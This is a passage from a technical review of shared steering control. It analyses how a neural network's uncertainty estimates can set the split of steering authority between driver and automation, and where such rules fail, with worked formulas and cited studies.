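Uncertainty estimates get worse when conditions differ from the training data, which is when they matter most. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, shows that calibration error grows as images become more corrupted, and that it grows least for ensembles. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) found that calibration was generally worse on a dataset left out of training.

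*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that TransFuser++, a newer driving network tested in CARLA, still doesn't explicitly model uncertainty. The network can use the confidence of its speed prediction but has nothing similar for steering.

Models that do produce a spread often make it too narrow. *DriveOddsBench* (2026) tested world models, which generate video of what might happen next on a road. Each model produced 16 possible futures. If these came from the true distribution, the real value of a measured quantity, such as the gap to the car in front, would fall outside the range of the 16 predicted values in 2 out of 17 cases, or 12 percent. For the tested models it happened 2.38 to 5.20 times as often, or in roughly 28 to 61 percent of cases. The same count would be a simple test for a steering network. With 10 dropout passes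 and an accurate spread, the driver's command should fall outside the range of the outputs about 18 percent of the time. It would probably do so more often, because dropout leaves out aleatoric uncertainty.

Much of the recent work concerns vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, measured uncertainty as the disagreement between two copies of such a model. In simulation, the rank correlation between a task's uncertainty and the model's failure rate was 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44 for three models. On a real robot arm with unfamiliar objects in the background, the method predicted failure with a balanced accuracy of 73 percent, where guessing gives 50. Using four copies raised this to 78 percent but made the model take about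 2.5 times as long to respond.

When Keller and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found a problem with relying on the correlation of 0.71. The number of training examples for each task gave a correlation of 0.82, higher than any uncertainty estimate. Within a single task, the disagreement ranked a failed attempt above a successful one only 55 percent of the time, and the best Gaussian process did so 61 percent of the time. The estimates were therefore useful for identifying which tasks the model had practised, but they barely predicted which attempts would fail.

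The same may be true of steering. The variance in Amini and colleagues' recordings was higher on tight turns, which were scarce, but that doesn't show whether it can identify the particular turn the network will get wrong, as the controller requires.

The estimates ranked failures better, correctly 75 to 79 percent of the time, when Keller and colleagues deliberately changed the inputs, for instance by blacking out a camera or rewording the instruction. Snow on a road is perhaps closer to this case, since it visibly changes the image.

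A network can also be confident and perform poorly even when nothing has obviously changed. Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, had engineers rate the quality of 908 successful runs by simulated robot arms. Several of the paper's eight uncertainty measures correlated moderately or strongly with the ratings. But one model, π0, moved poorly even though its uncertainty was generally low.

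### Wrong with low variance

The worst case for the steering rule is a network whose outputs agree on the wrong command. Suppose a line of fresh tar runs off to the right and looks like a lane marking. If the network has learned to follow such lines, almost every thinned version of it will follow this one. Outputs of 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 degrees have a variance of less than 0.01 square degrees, so the driver's share is close to zero even if the right command is −2 degrees. An ensemble can fail in the same way, because its networks learned from the same recordings.

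The variance may also stop rising when errors are large, which is when it is most useful. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Absolute Pose Regression* (2025) tested networks that estimate a camera's position from its image, under lighting very different from that in training. The paper's own method estimated uncertainty that increased with small errors but became "numb" to larger ones. A steering rule tuned on small errors would give the driver too little help with large ones.

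The usual fix is recalibration, in which engineers compare the predicted uncertainties with the actual errors on a separate set of recordings and fit a correction. For steering, they can correct the quantiles of the predicted distribution, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* explains. This fixes the network in the example above, whose standard deviations were all ten times too small, although retuning *κ* would have the same effect.

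Recalibration can't fix the blind network. A correction that raises a low variance raises it for every frame with that variance, including those where the network is right. CoSel's collision predictor had this problem. Of the paths for which it predicted zero risk from the car's own detections, 7.1 percent led to a collision with another road user. Recalibration could raise the predicted risk for all these paths from zero to 7.1 percent, but it wouldn't show which ones were dangerous.

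A correction can also fail for a group of cases that differs from the average. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested a safety margin around the predicted positions of vehicles in recorded traffic. A standard method set the margin to contain the true position 90 percent of the time, but for turning vehicles the margin contained it only 66.9 percent of the time.

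Engineers could instead train the network itself to give better confidence values. *CalVLA* (2026) did this for robots and separated failures from successes better than several of the untrained alternatives, but the robots then completed fewer tasks on average. In a steering network, a more accurate variance may not make up for worse steering.

A separate detector of unfamiliar input can catch some confident errors, because it doesn't depend on agreement among the network's outputs. In Grewal and colleagues' simulations of extreme weather, an autoencoder caught 95 percent of failures, and 72 percent of its alarms were correct, compared with 22 percent of dropout's. But when faulty networks drove on sunny roads, the autoencoder caught only 57 percent of failures, while dropout caught 95 percent. The images there were familiar, and the autoencoder doesn't examine the steering network, where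 the fault was.

Unfamiliar input also isn't always harmful. Römer and colleagues found that two detectors of unfamiliar input raised no alarm on only 58 and 54 percent of successful runs, compared with 81 percent for a detector based on disagreement between two models. A steering controller that used either of the first two would often give the driver more control because of an odd billboard or an unusual truck.

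Using both kinds of signal would cover more cases, but it would still miss the line of tar if the image looks ordinary and the outputs agree. Catching that error requires information from the driver or another sensor. When the CoSel team added detections from roadside sensors, the share of supposedly riskless paths that ended in a collision fell from 7.1 to 2.9 percent.

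## How should a variance be turned into a steering weight?

Amini and colleagues multiply the variance by a constant, *κ*, without deriving the rule from anything more basic. Inverse-variance weighting, a standard statistical method for combining two noisy measurements of the same quantity, gives more weight to the less noisy one. Applied to steering, it produces nearly the same rule when the network's variance is low, and it gives *κ* a meaning.

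### The blend with the smallest error

Treat the two commands as estimates of the right command *y*, each with an error:

$$u_N = y + e_N, \qquad u_H = y + e_H$$

Assume that both errors average zero over many frames, and that they are independent, so that knowing one doesn't help to predict the other. Write *V_N* and *V_H* for their variances. The error of the blended command is (1 − *w*)*e_N* + *w e_H*, and its variance is

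$$V(w) = (1-w)^2\,V_N + w^2\,V_H$$

This is lowest where its slope, −2(1 − *w*)*V_N* + 2*wV_H*, is zero:

$$w = \frac{V_N}{V_N+V_H}, \qquad V_{\min} = \frac{V_N V_H}{V_N+V_H}$$

If the network's errors have a standard deviation of 2 degrees and the driver's 4 degrees, the variances are 4 and 16. The driver's share is then 4/20, or 0.2, and the blended variance is 3.2. This is only slightly better than the network alone, as the standard deviation falls from 2 degrees to about 1.8. An equal split would give a variance of 5, which is worse than leaving the driver out. The weight doesn't have to be very accurate, though, because any driver's share between 0 and 0.4 does at least as well here as the network alone.

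In *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, Trautman (2015) derived a formula of the same form from a probabilistic model of a person and a robot moving through a crowd. Trautman's formula replaces *V_H* with a parameter for how closely the robot must follow its operator. A designer chooses this parameter, and it need not depend on how accurately the operator steers.

### What κ stands for

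When *V_N* is much smaller than *V_H*, the denominator is almost equal to *V_H*, and

$$w \approx \frac{V_N}{V_H}$$

The published rule is *w* = *κ*Var, so *κ* takes the place of 1/*V_H*. An engineer who tunes *κ* therefore makes an assumption about how well people drive. The value of 100,000 square metres in the earlier example implies that the driver's errors have a standard deviation of 0.0032 per metre, which is about a third of the curvature of a 100-metre bend. *κ* should be higher if drivers are more accurate than that, or if Var understates the network's actual squared error, *V_N*. For example, if Var is always a tenth of *V_N*, *κ* should be 10/*V_H*.

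The linear rule approximates the minimum-variance rule well except when the driver and the network are about equally accurate. Let *r* be *V_N*/*V_H*, and let *κ* be 1/*V_H*. Up to *r* = 1, the linear rule gives a blended variance of 1 + *r*³ times the minimum. If the standard deviation is 2 degrees for the network and 4 for the driver, *r* is 0.25 and the excess is under 2 percent. At *r* = 1 the variance is twice the minimum, because the linear rule gives the driver all the weight when an equal split would be best. Beyond that point the driver's weight stays at its cap of 1, and the ratio to the minimum is 1 + 1/*r*, which falls as *r* grows.

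A constant *κ* also means a constant *V_H*, whether the driver is alert or half asleep. Robotics researchers who use the full formula have the same difficulty. In *Programming by Demonstration for Shared Control with an Application in Teleoperation* (Zeestraten, Havoutis and Calinon, 2018), people remotely operated a robot arm to remove and replace a cover on a full-size model of a part from the Large Hadron Collider. The automation learned the right orientation of the robot's hand from demonstrations, and its variance was low where the demonstrations agreed. The team set the operator's variance by hand, at 0.5 for two axes of rotation and 0.001 for the axis that unlocks the cover. If the automation's variance were 0.05 on every axis, the operator's share would be 9 percent on two axes and 98 percent on the third.

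The 11 participants were not significantly faster with this blend than with manual control in any phase of the task, but 55 percent preferred it, while 27 percent preferred a haptic version and 18 percent preferred manual control. Zeestraten and colleagues point to a system by Usmani and colleagues that estimates the operator's reliability from what the operator can see, and they ask who should have the final say. The same question would arise in a car that reduced the driver's share of the steering because it was dark.

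### When the errors are related

Independence is probably the least realistic assumption. Fog can hide the same lane edge from the camera and the driver, and both may then steer towards the same wrong line. Let *C* be the covariance of the two errors, which is positive when they tend to go in the same direction. The blended variance gains a term 2*w*(1 − *w*)*C*, and the best weight becomes

$$w = \frac{V_N - C}{V_N + V_H - 2C}$$

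Take the same two standard deviations, 2 and 4 degrees, with a correlation of 0.5. The covariance is 0.5 × 2 × 4 = 4, so

$$w = \frac{4-4}{4+16-8} = 0$$

The driver's share of the steering now drops from a fifth to zero, although neither the driver nor the network has become more or less accurate. With these numbers, the driver's error is the network's error plus an unrelated error with a variance of 12, so the driver's command adds no useful information to the network's.

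At a correlation of 0.75, the formula gives the driver a weight of −0.25, which would steer the car away from the driver's command. This is statistically correct but unacceptable, so a controller would have to keep the driver's weight from falling below zero or some guaranteed minimum.

Positive correlation between the driver's and the network's errors shifts weight toward whichever party is more accurate. If fog raises the network's standard deviation to 6 degrees and leaves the driver's at 4, the driver gets 69 percent of the weight when the errors are independent and 86 percent when their correlation is 0.5. To use this formula, an engineer would need to know the correlation in each kind of weather and estimate it from drives on which the right command is known. Ordinary recordings can't be used for this estimate, because the driver's command is assumed to be the right one.

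The other assumptions fail in more familiar ways:

- **Errors that average zero.** In the earlier example of a line of tar, the network is wrong by 7 degrees with almost no variance. If the controller knew about this bias, it could use the mean squared error of about 49 in place of the variance, and a driver with a variance of 16 would get 75 percent of the steering instead of almost none.
- **One right command.** The formula treats every difference between driver and network as an error by one or both. A driver who wants to pull over isn't making an error, and averaging can't bring the two commands closer to a shared target that doesn't exist.
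- **Errors that cost the same in both directions.** Minimizing variance treats 3 degrees too far left and 3 degrees too far right as equally bad. With a lorry on the left and an empty shoulder on the right, they aren't.

### Shapes for the weight function

Any function that rises with the variance would follow the same general idea, so an engineer could use a formula other than these two. The table compares four such functions, with the variance *V* in square degrees. The value 16 is the threshold in the linear and step rules, the driver's variance in the saturating rule, and the midpoint of the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve.

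| Rule | Human weight | *V* = 1 | *V* = 4 | *V* = 15 | *V* = 17 | *V* = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped linear | min(1, *V*/16) | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 1 | 1 |
| Saturating | *V*/(*V* + 16) | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Step | 0 below 16, otherwise 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(−(*V* − 16)/4)) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.98 |

The saturating rule is the minimum-variance formula. It is the least sensitive to noise near the reference point, which matters because a variance estimated from 10 dropout passes has a standard error of about 47 percent. If the true variance is 16, estimates between 8.5 and 23.5 would be common. Over that range, the driver's share runs from 0.35 to 0.59 with the saturating rule, from 0.53 to 1 with the linear rule and from 0.13 to 0.87 with the sigmoid. The step rule would switch the driver between no control and full control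 from one frame to the next.

But the saturating rule never gives the driver full control. At a variance of 144 (a standard deviation of 12 degrees), the network still has a tenth of the steering. Zeestraten and colleagues gave their robot's automation a variance of 10 wherever it had no demonstrations, so it keeps about 5 percent of the control when the operator's variance is 0.5. That may be harmless for a slow robot arm, but on a road an engineer might prefer a rule in which the driver's weight can reach 1.

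On ordinary roads, the step and the sigmoid do better at keeping the driver's share near zero despite small changes in variance. Whether this is desirable depends on how much help the network needs there. The sigmoid has two numbers to tune, its midpoint and width, while the other three have one each.

Sometimes the task itself fixes the curve. Owan and colleagues wanted a robot arm to put a peg in a hole whose position it knew only roughly. They set the human weight equal to the probability that the peg had already reached the surface:

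$$w = \frac{1}{2}\left[1-\operatorname{erf}\left(\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)\right]$$

Here *d* is the distance to the expected surface, *σ* is the standard deviation of the surface's true position, and erf gives areas under a bell curve. The operator's share is 2 percent at two standard deviations from the surface, 16 percent at one, and 50 percent at the surface. The formula has no constant to tune because *σ* comes from knowledge of the workpiece. For steering, the equivalent would be the probability that the network's command is unsafe at a given variance, which an engineer could estimate from simulated drives.

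Users could also adjust the weighting themselves. *User-customizable Shared Control* (2024) notes that weighting rules can confuse novices, so it lets people see and edit the weight function's parameters directly in a virtual-reality game where they steer a robot arm along a wire. A car could offer a setting for *κ*, but since *κ* stands for 1/*V_H*, drivers would be rating their own driving.

### When the weight changes

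A good weight for each frame can still produce bad steering over a sequence of frames. If the two commands hold still while the weight changes by Δ*w*, the steering changes by

$$\Delta u = \Delta w\,(u_H - u_N)$$

Suppose the car enters a patch of shadow and the weight jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 while the driver's and network's commands differ by 5 degrees. The steering then jumps by 3 degrees, although neither command has changed.

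The jump can be worse if the driver has been compensating for a small share. If the driver wants the car to steer 5 degrees, the network's command is 3 degrees, and the driver's share is 0.2, the driver has to turn the wheel to 13 degrees. When the share jumps to 0.8, the car steers 11 degrees until the driver unwinds the wheel.

Owan and colleagues saw this kind of rapid switching, called chattering, in their robot when the operator and the machine disagreed strongly and the peg was at a distance where the weight was changing quickly. A plausible cause is a feedback loop in which the weight affects how the robot moves, and the robot's new position changes the weight. A car has a similar loop, because steering changes what the camera sees, and therefore the variance.

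They stopped the chattering with a low-pass filter, which makes the weight follow its target gradually:

$$\xi\,\frac{dw}{dt} + w = w_{\text{target}}$$

The time constant *ξ* is the time the weight takes to cover 63 percent of a sudden change. The paper sets it to 0.08 seconds, slightly shorter than the 0.1 seconds it gives for a human neuromuscular reflex. In the shadow example, the weight would reach 0.58 after 0.08 seconds and cover 95 percent of the change after 0.24 seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels about 7 metres in those 0.24 seconds.

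A filter this short removes only part of the noise from dropout. At 30 frames per second, it would reduce a random error of 47 percent in the variance to about 21 percent. A time constant of one second would reduce the error to 6 percent, but the weight would then take 3 seconds, or 83 metres at the same speed, to cover 95 percent of a real change. More passes per frame would reduce the noise without this delay. The controller could also switch off the same sets of units on every frame. The variance would then not jump just because the sets had changed, but any error from the choice of sets would remain.

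A rate limit caps how fast the weight can change. At a limit of 1 per second, a change from 0.2 to 0.8 takes 0.6 seconds, and with a 5-degree disagreement the steering moves at 5 degrees per second. An engineer could instead limit the product of the weight's rate and the disagreement, which would let the weight change faster when the commands are closer together. However, the driver may need control quickly when the disagreement is large. One compromise is to let the weight rise quickly and fall slowly, so that the delay mostly affects the return of control to the network.

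Hysteresis uses one threshold when the variance is rising and a lower one when it is falling. A step rule could give the driver control when the variance rises above 16 and take it back only when the variance falls below 8. Compared with a single threshold at 16, the driver gets control just as soon but keeps it longer. The same road can also produce different weights depending on what came before it, which a driver may find hard to learn. The gap between the thresholds also has to be wider than the noise in the variance estimates. With a true variance of 12 and 10 passes, estimates would often range from about 6 to 18 and cross both thresholds, whereas with 100 passes they would mostly stay between 10 and 14.

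A controller can also try to reduce the disagreement between driver and automation. Izadi's doctoral dissertation on haptic steering describes one that plans ahead to keep this disagreement small while performing the task well. In numerical tests, it could reduce the disagreement when the driver's own command was enough to avoid an obstacle.

### Stability under a changing weight

Smoothing makes instability less likely but doesn't rule it out. In a doctoral thesis, Marcano Sandoval developed a steering controller for cars that assists the driver at different levels of torque and aims to stay stable at each. Stability at each level is necessary, but it isn't sufficient when the weight keeps changing, because switching between two stable systems can produce an unstable one.

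Much of the work on this problem comes from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and concerns robot arms. In *Passive Variable Impedance for Shared Control*, Mühlbauer, Werner and colleagues (2026) study automation that pulls an arm towards a target like a spring. They combine several such pulls by inverse-variance weighting and note that earlier methods of this kind, including their own, lacked a proof of stability.

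Their analysis uses passivity. A passive system can't release more energy than it has stored or received from outside. A spring of stiffness *k*, stretched by a distance *x*, stores ½*kx*². Multiplying the spring's force by a weight multiplies its stiffness by the same amount, so doubling the weight while the spring is stretched doubles the stored energy. A spring that held 0.4 joules now holds 0.8, although the person holding the arm supplied none of the added energy. The arm can later release that energy as motion.

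Mühlbauer and colleagues prevent this by limiting either the increase in stiffness or the stretch of the spring to what the available power allows. When the target is stationary, that power comes only from the person moving the arm. They tested the method in simulation and on real robots. Changes in the weight may again be delayed until enough energy is available. Balachandran, De Stefano and colleagues (2022), in *Passive arbitration in adaptive shared control of robots*, found that an existing method for safely scaling forces made the robot's position drift, and they too changed the stiffness instead.

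The DLR study closest to uncertainty-weighted steering is *Adaptive Authority Allocation in Shared Control of Robots Using Bayesian Filters* (Balachandran, Mishra and colleagues, 2020). It derives the weights from a Bayesian filter, which updates an estimate with each new measurement and tracks how uncertain the estimate is. The filter adapts to the measurement noise while the robot works. According to *Model-Augmented Haptic Telemanipulation* (Hulin, Panzirsch and colleagues, 2021), control shifts to the operator when the robot's measurements get noisy and returns smoothly to the automation when they improve.

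Balachandran and colleagues proved that their system stays stable while the weights change, even with a communication delay between operator and robot. In their user study, people performed the task significantly better with the system than with pure teleoperation, in which the operator has no automated help. That comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from adapting the weight and how much from having any automation at all.

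Hulin and colleagues describe a problem with fixed weights from a project on assembling small satellites. When the vision system gave noisy measurements and misplaced its guiding forces, operators had to push harder to overcome those forces because the automation's share stayed the same. They also warn that adaptive weights are sensitive to whether the filter converges on a good estimate. The network computes a dropout variance afresh for each frame, so the variance needs no time to settle but is noisier.

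The proof doesn't extend to the steering rule without further work. It covers a particular robot controller whose weight comes from a filter, while the steering rule's weight comes from a neural network whose variance depends on what the camera sees. The rule also averages steering commands rather than forces, so the energy argument applies to it less directly. Even for robots, *A Stable and Transparent Framework for Adaptive Shared Control of Robots* (Balachandran, 2024) describes stability with communication delays as not extensively studied.

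Communication delay hardly matters for a driver in the car, but it would make a remote driver's commands less accurate. If the right steering angle is changing by 10 degrees per second, a command that arrives half a second late is 5 degrees out of date. This adds 25 square degrees to the driver's expected squared error, raising it from 16 to 41, and lowers the driver's minimum-variance share from 20 to 9 percent.

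Besides reducing the share, a system can wait for the human's command. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (Tabassum and Bai, 2021) simulated unmanned aircraft whose pilots' commands could arrive up to 10 seconds late. The system estimated how long the aircraft could safely wait for the pilot before avoiding another aircraft by itself. Over 10,000 simulated encounters, it used the pilots' commands about 16 percent more than the onboard system alone, without causing any near collisions. A car on a bend can rarely wait for seconds, so this approach would help mainly with slower decisions, such as when to change lanes.

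## What happens when the driver is wrong, or the network is confidently wrong?

Amini and colleagues compute the human weight from the network's outputs alone, so a driver watching the road gets the same share of the steering as one reading a message.

### Four cases

Suppose the right steering-wheel angle is 5 degrees and the driver's share of the steering is *w* = min(1, Var/16), where Var is the network's variance in square degrees. When the network is confident, its variance is 0.8 and the driver has 5 percent of the steering. When it is uncertain, its variance is 20 and the driver has all of it. The table shows the resulting steering angle.

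| | Driver right (5 degrees) | Driver wrong (−15 degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Network sure | 5 if the network also commands 5, but 11.7 if it commands 12 | 4 if the network commands 5 |
| Network unsure | 5 | −15 |

The rule works well when the network is confident and right but the driver is wrong, and when the network is uncertain and control shifts to a driver who knows what to do. It fails when the network is confident but wrong, or when the network is uncertain and the driver is wrong.

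A network can be sure and wrong, as in the example of the line of tar, where all its thinned versions make the same mistake. A driver who sees the mistake and steers 5 degrees gets 11.7. They can compensate by turning the wheel further, and the angle they need for a target *y* is

$$u_H = u_N + \frac{y-u_N}{w}$$

With *w* = 0.05, the driver must steer to 12 − 7/0.05, or −128 degrees, which is about a third of a turn to the left, to follow a gentle bend to the right. With *w* = 0.01, the angle is −688 degrees. Most steering wheels don't turn that far, so the driver can't correct the car's path however quickly they react.

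The opposite failure happens when the network is unsure and the driver is distracted. The network's answers may be spread widely around an average of 6 degrees, which is far better than −15, but the rule gives that average no weight. It wrongly treats high variance in the network's answers as evidence that the driver's command is right. If the driver has let go of the wheel, full human control lets the car go roughly straight on instead of following the bend.

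The rule may also make this second failure more likely. On clear, familiar roads the driver has little to do for long periods, and then the driver's share jumps when the network becomes uncertain. *Lateral Evasive Maneuver with Shared Control Algorithm*, a simulator study, notes that people drive significantly worse when they oversee automation without taking an active part.

### The person as the default

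In parallel autonomy, as Schwarting and colleagues define it, *w* starts at 1 and falls only to prevent an accident. *Shared Steering Control for Lane Keeping and Obstacle Avoidance Based on Multi-Objective MPC* simulates a driver who does nothing when an obstacle appears. The controller follows the driver's commands until it detects a collision risk, then shifts the weight towards its own. *Can Shared Control Improve Overtaking Performance?* describes a gentler version for overtaking, which the team tried with real drivers in a simulator. The system corrects the steering with a torque proportional to the risk of hitting an oncoming vehicle.

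This default removes most of the lock-out. A driver who ignores the line of tar keeps full control unless the system wrongly predicts a collision. The default does not directly help a distracted driver when the system is unsure, because both designs then leave the steering to the driver. But someone who has been steering all along is probably more attentive than someone who has just been given control. The drawback is that the driver gets no relief on an ordinary road, where the network is most useful.

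### A minimum share or an override

An engineer who wants to keep the variance rule can guarantee the driver a minimum share:

$$w = \max\big(w_{\min},\ \min(1,\ \kappa\,\mathrm{Var})\big)$$

The next table compares four minimums. The middle column shows how far the driver must turn the wheel to steer 5 degrees when a confident network commands 12. The last column shows how far a driver who is 30 degrees off can pull the steering away from a confident network's correct command.

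| Minimum human share | Wheel angle needed to correct the network | Steering error that a wrong driver causes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −338 degrees | 0.6 degrees |
| 0.1 | −58 degrees | 3 degrees |
| 0.3 | −11 degrees | 9 degrees |
| 0.5 | −2 degrees | 15 degrees |

Doubling the driver's minimum share of the steering halves the extra turning an attentive driver needs to correct the network, but it also doubles the damage an inattentive driver can do. No fixed minimum suits both drivers, because it stays the same whether or not the driver is paying attention.

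*Context-Aware Adaptive Shared Control for Magnetically-Driven Bimanual Dexterous Micromanipulation* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that never lets the operator's weight fall below 0.1. Eight people used it to steer a 4-millimetre magnetic robot through a model of branching blood vessels. They could squeeze the handles to show that they wanted more control, and a network took their grip force into account when it set the weights. The robot touched the vessel walls 0.45 times per trial on average, compared with 2.24 under manual control. Wang and colleagues didn't test the system without the minimum, so its effect is unknown. A tenth of the control is also more useful to the operator of a slow robot, who has time to push harder, than to a driver at 100 km/h.

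An override is more drastic, because *w* goes to 1 when the driver pushes hard enough on the wheel, whatever the network's variance. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) tested an override with 24 people in a driving simulator. The car overtook slower traffic on a two-way road at 50 km/h, and once in every automated trial it steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. In one mode, a driver torque above 0.2 newton metres switched the automation off, and it began to return after the torque had stayed below that level for a second. The other mode was haptic shared control.

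Drivers did worse in the override mode than in the haptic mode. They reacted 1.33 standard deviations later, their peak torque was 0.57 standard deviations higher, and their shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist was 0.35 standard deviations lower. Part of the difference in reaction time may come from how the team timed responses, which was from the first opposing torque in the haptic mode and from the change of authority in the override mode. George and colleagues also note that neither mode was state of the art and that the override mode had no audible warnings. Still, an override only helps once the driver has noticed the problem, and a network that is confidently wrong doesn't alert the driver to it.

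Drivers with shorter reaction times reported feeling less in control, the opposite of what George and colleagues expected.

The override threshold is another compromise. If it is low, a hand resting on the wheel can switch the automation off, and if it is high, the driver has to fight for control in an emergency. A driver who is wrong can override the network just as easily as one who is right. The override also has legal and moral consequences. *Lateral Evasive Maneuver with Shared Control Algorithm* cites a study which found that the driver, not the automation, is blamed for a crash when the driver could have overridden it. If few people could use the override in time, it may shift blame to drivers more than it prevents crashes.

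### Predicting where the driver is heading

A fixed minimum and an override work the same way for every driver. Another approach is to estimate whether a particular driver is about to do something dangerous.

Huang, McGill and colleagues (2020), in *CARPAL*, did this with a network that predicts the driver's path over the next three seconds from the camera image, the steering and the car's recent movement. It produces a range of possible paths. Each path has a utility, a score for how good it is, which is the average over its positions *s* of

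$$r(s) = r_{\text{safe}}(s) + 0.1\, r_{\text{intent}}(s)$$

The safety term rises with the distance to the nearest obstacle and levels off once there is plenty of room. The intent term is higher at positions the driver is more likely to pass through. A backup planner produces alternative paths, and the network estimates their utilities too.

The decision depends on four numbers, the mean and variance of the utility for the driver's predicted paths (*μ_H* and *σ_H²*) and for the planner's paths (*μ_P* and *σ_P²*):

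- **The driver's mean is at least as high as the planner's:** the system does nothing, and *w* stays at 1.
- **The planner's mean is higher and both variances are below a threshold:** the system takes over, and *w* drops to 0.
- **The planner's mean is higher but either variance is above the threshold:** the system warns the driver, and *w* stays at 1.

These variances measure uncertainty about how good the outcome will be, whereas the variance in the steering rule measures the spread of the commands. The two can differ a lot. Suppose the system can't predict whether the driver will clip the front or the back of a parked car. The path is uncertain, but every possible path ends in a collision, so the utility is low and fairly certain, and the system can intervene. A controller that waited for an accurate prediction of the path would do nothing. Huang and colleagues compared CARPAL with a controller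 of that kind, which missed many of the cases that needed intervention.

To make the planner's variance realistic, they trained the network with obstacles randomly added to the planner's map or removed from it. This imitates real sensor errors and gives the system an estimate of its own plan's uncertainty, which Schwarting's version of parallel autonomy lacked.

Huang and colleagues tested CARPAL on recordings from 30 hours of urban driving by a safety driver. The recordings contained no risky situations, so they made a tenth of the test examples risky by scaling up the car's movement by 20 percent or painting obstacles into the images. At the same rate of correct interventions, CARPAL raised fewer false alarms than a controller that assumed the car would keep its current velocity. In the risky examples, it improved the utility by 35.6 percent on average. Because the test used recordings,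 no driver reacted to an intervention or a warning.

CARPAL can still be confidently wrong. Huang and colleagues mention that the image network they used has trouble detecting fences. If the system assigned high utility and low variance to a path through a fence, it could take control from a driver who was correctly steering away from the fence. Because the intervention is all or nothing, the driver would then have no control.

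### Watching where the pilot looks

A driver's eyes may give away inattention before the steering does. Yin, Chahine and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention*, built a system called Air-Guardian on this idea, for aircraft. An eye tracker records where the pilot is looking. For the network, an algorithm computes a saliency map, which shows how strongly each part of the image influences the output. The system finds the centre of each and measures the distance between them:

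$$w = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \lVert c_H - c_N\rVert \le d \\ 0 & \text{if } \lVert c_H - c_N\rVert > d \end{cases}$$

Here *c_H* is the centre of the pilot's gaze, *c_N* is the centre of the network's saliency map and *d* is a threshold. The pilot flies by default, and the network takes over when the two centres are too far apart. (The inequality in the paper is printed the other way round, but its text describes this version throughout.)

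Six people flew a simulated aircraft through a canyon, ten rounds each with the guardian and ten without. The collision rate was 23 percent with the guardian and 46 percent without it. The experiment doesn't show that using gaze caused this large improvement. A network that took over at random moments might also have reduced collisions if it flew better than the participants, who had no training in the task. Yin and colleagues chose untrained people because their network was no better than a professional pilot. A useful comparison would have been a guardian that took over equally often but ignored the pilot's eyes.

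The method also assumes that the network is attending to the right place. If a pilot spots a hazard that the network missed and looks at it, the two centres will move apart and the pilot will lose control of the aircraft. This is the same lock-out as before, but here the pilot's attention causes it. In a car, a glance at a mirror or at a child on the pavement could have the same effect.

### Judging the driver by their steering

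Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance in Human-Machine Shared Control*, set the weight by two scores, which they call the driver's insight and ability. Both come from a function *V*(*x*) that measures how close the car's state *x* is to a collision that nobody could avoid. It is negative while there is still a way out, and more negative states are safer. A related function, *Q*(*x*, *u_H*), gives the corresponding value if the driver's current command is carried out. Insight is the ratio

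$$\text{insight} = \frac{Q(x,u_H)}{V(x)}$$

If the best available action has a value of −10 and the driver's has a value of −3, the insight is 0.3. An action that leads to an unavoidable collision gets 0.

Ability depends only on *V*(*x*), so it really measures the situation. A racing driver and a learner have the same ability score if their cars are in the same position and moving in the same way. After passing both scores through S-shaped curves to get *s_I* and *s_A*, the controller sets

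$$w = 1 - \max\big(m,\ (1-s_I)(1-s_A)\big)$$

The constant *m* guarantees a minimum share to the machine, whereas Wang and colleagues guaranteed one to the operator. If *s_I* is 0.2 and *s_A* is 0.3, the driver's share is 44 percent. If *s_I* rises to 0.9 because the driver has begun to swerve correctly, the share rises to 93 percent, provided that *m* is no more than 0.07. Either score can return control to the driver. This gives some protection if the sensors miss an obstacle, because the car's state then looks safe, so *s_A* is high and the driver keeps most of the steering.

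In simulation, the controller avoided a collision 93.4 percent of the time when the driver's insight was 0.3, compared with 83.7 and 89.2 percent for two other learned controllers. At an insight of 0.7, all three avoided every collision, so the choice of controller mattered only when the driver was performing poorly. Zhao and colleagues also tested a real car on a closed road. In the most critical test, with two drivers, their controller avoided every collision and the comparison controller scraped the obstacle once. This result is encouraging but based on very little data. The experiment also compared whole controllers, so it can't show how much the driver scores helped.

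Hu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Composite Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control of Co-Driving Vehicles*, use only the two steering commands. Their cooperation index is the product of the commands, added up over a short time window:

$$CI = \int_{t-\Delta t}^{t} u_H\,u_N\,d\tau, \qquad w = 0.5 - c\,CI$$

where *c* is a positive constant. Commands in the same direction make the index positive and give the machine more control. Commands in opposite directions make it negative and give the driver more. If the commands are 4 and −4 degrees for one second and *c* is 0.02, the driver's share is 82 percent. If both are 4 degrees, it is 18 percent.

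This prevents lock-out when the driver steers against the network, but a drowsy driver who drifts left while the network steers right also gets 82 percent. The index can also rate disagreement as more cooperative than perfect agreement. Commands of 10 and 2 degrees have a product of 20, while commands of 4 and 4 degrees have a product of 16, so the pair that differs by 8 degrees scores higher. Hu and colleagues tested the controller in simulation with a mathematical model of a driver who follows the road, so their results don't cover drowsy drivers.

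### Confidence in the person's goal

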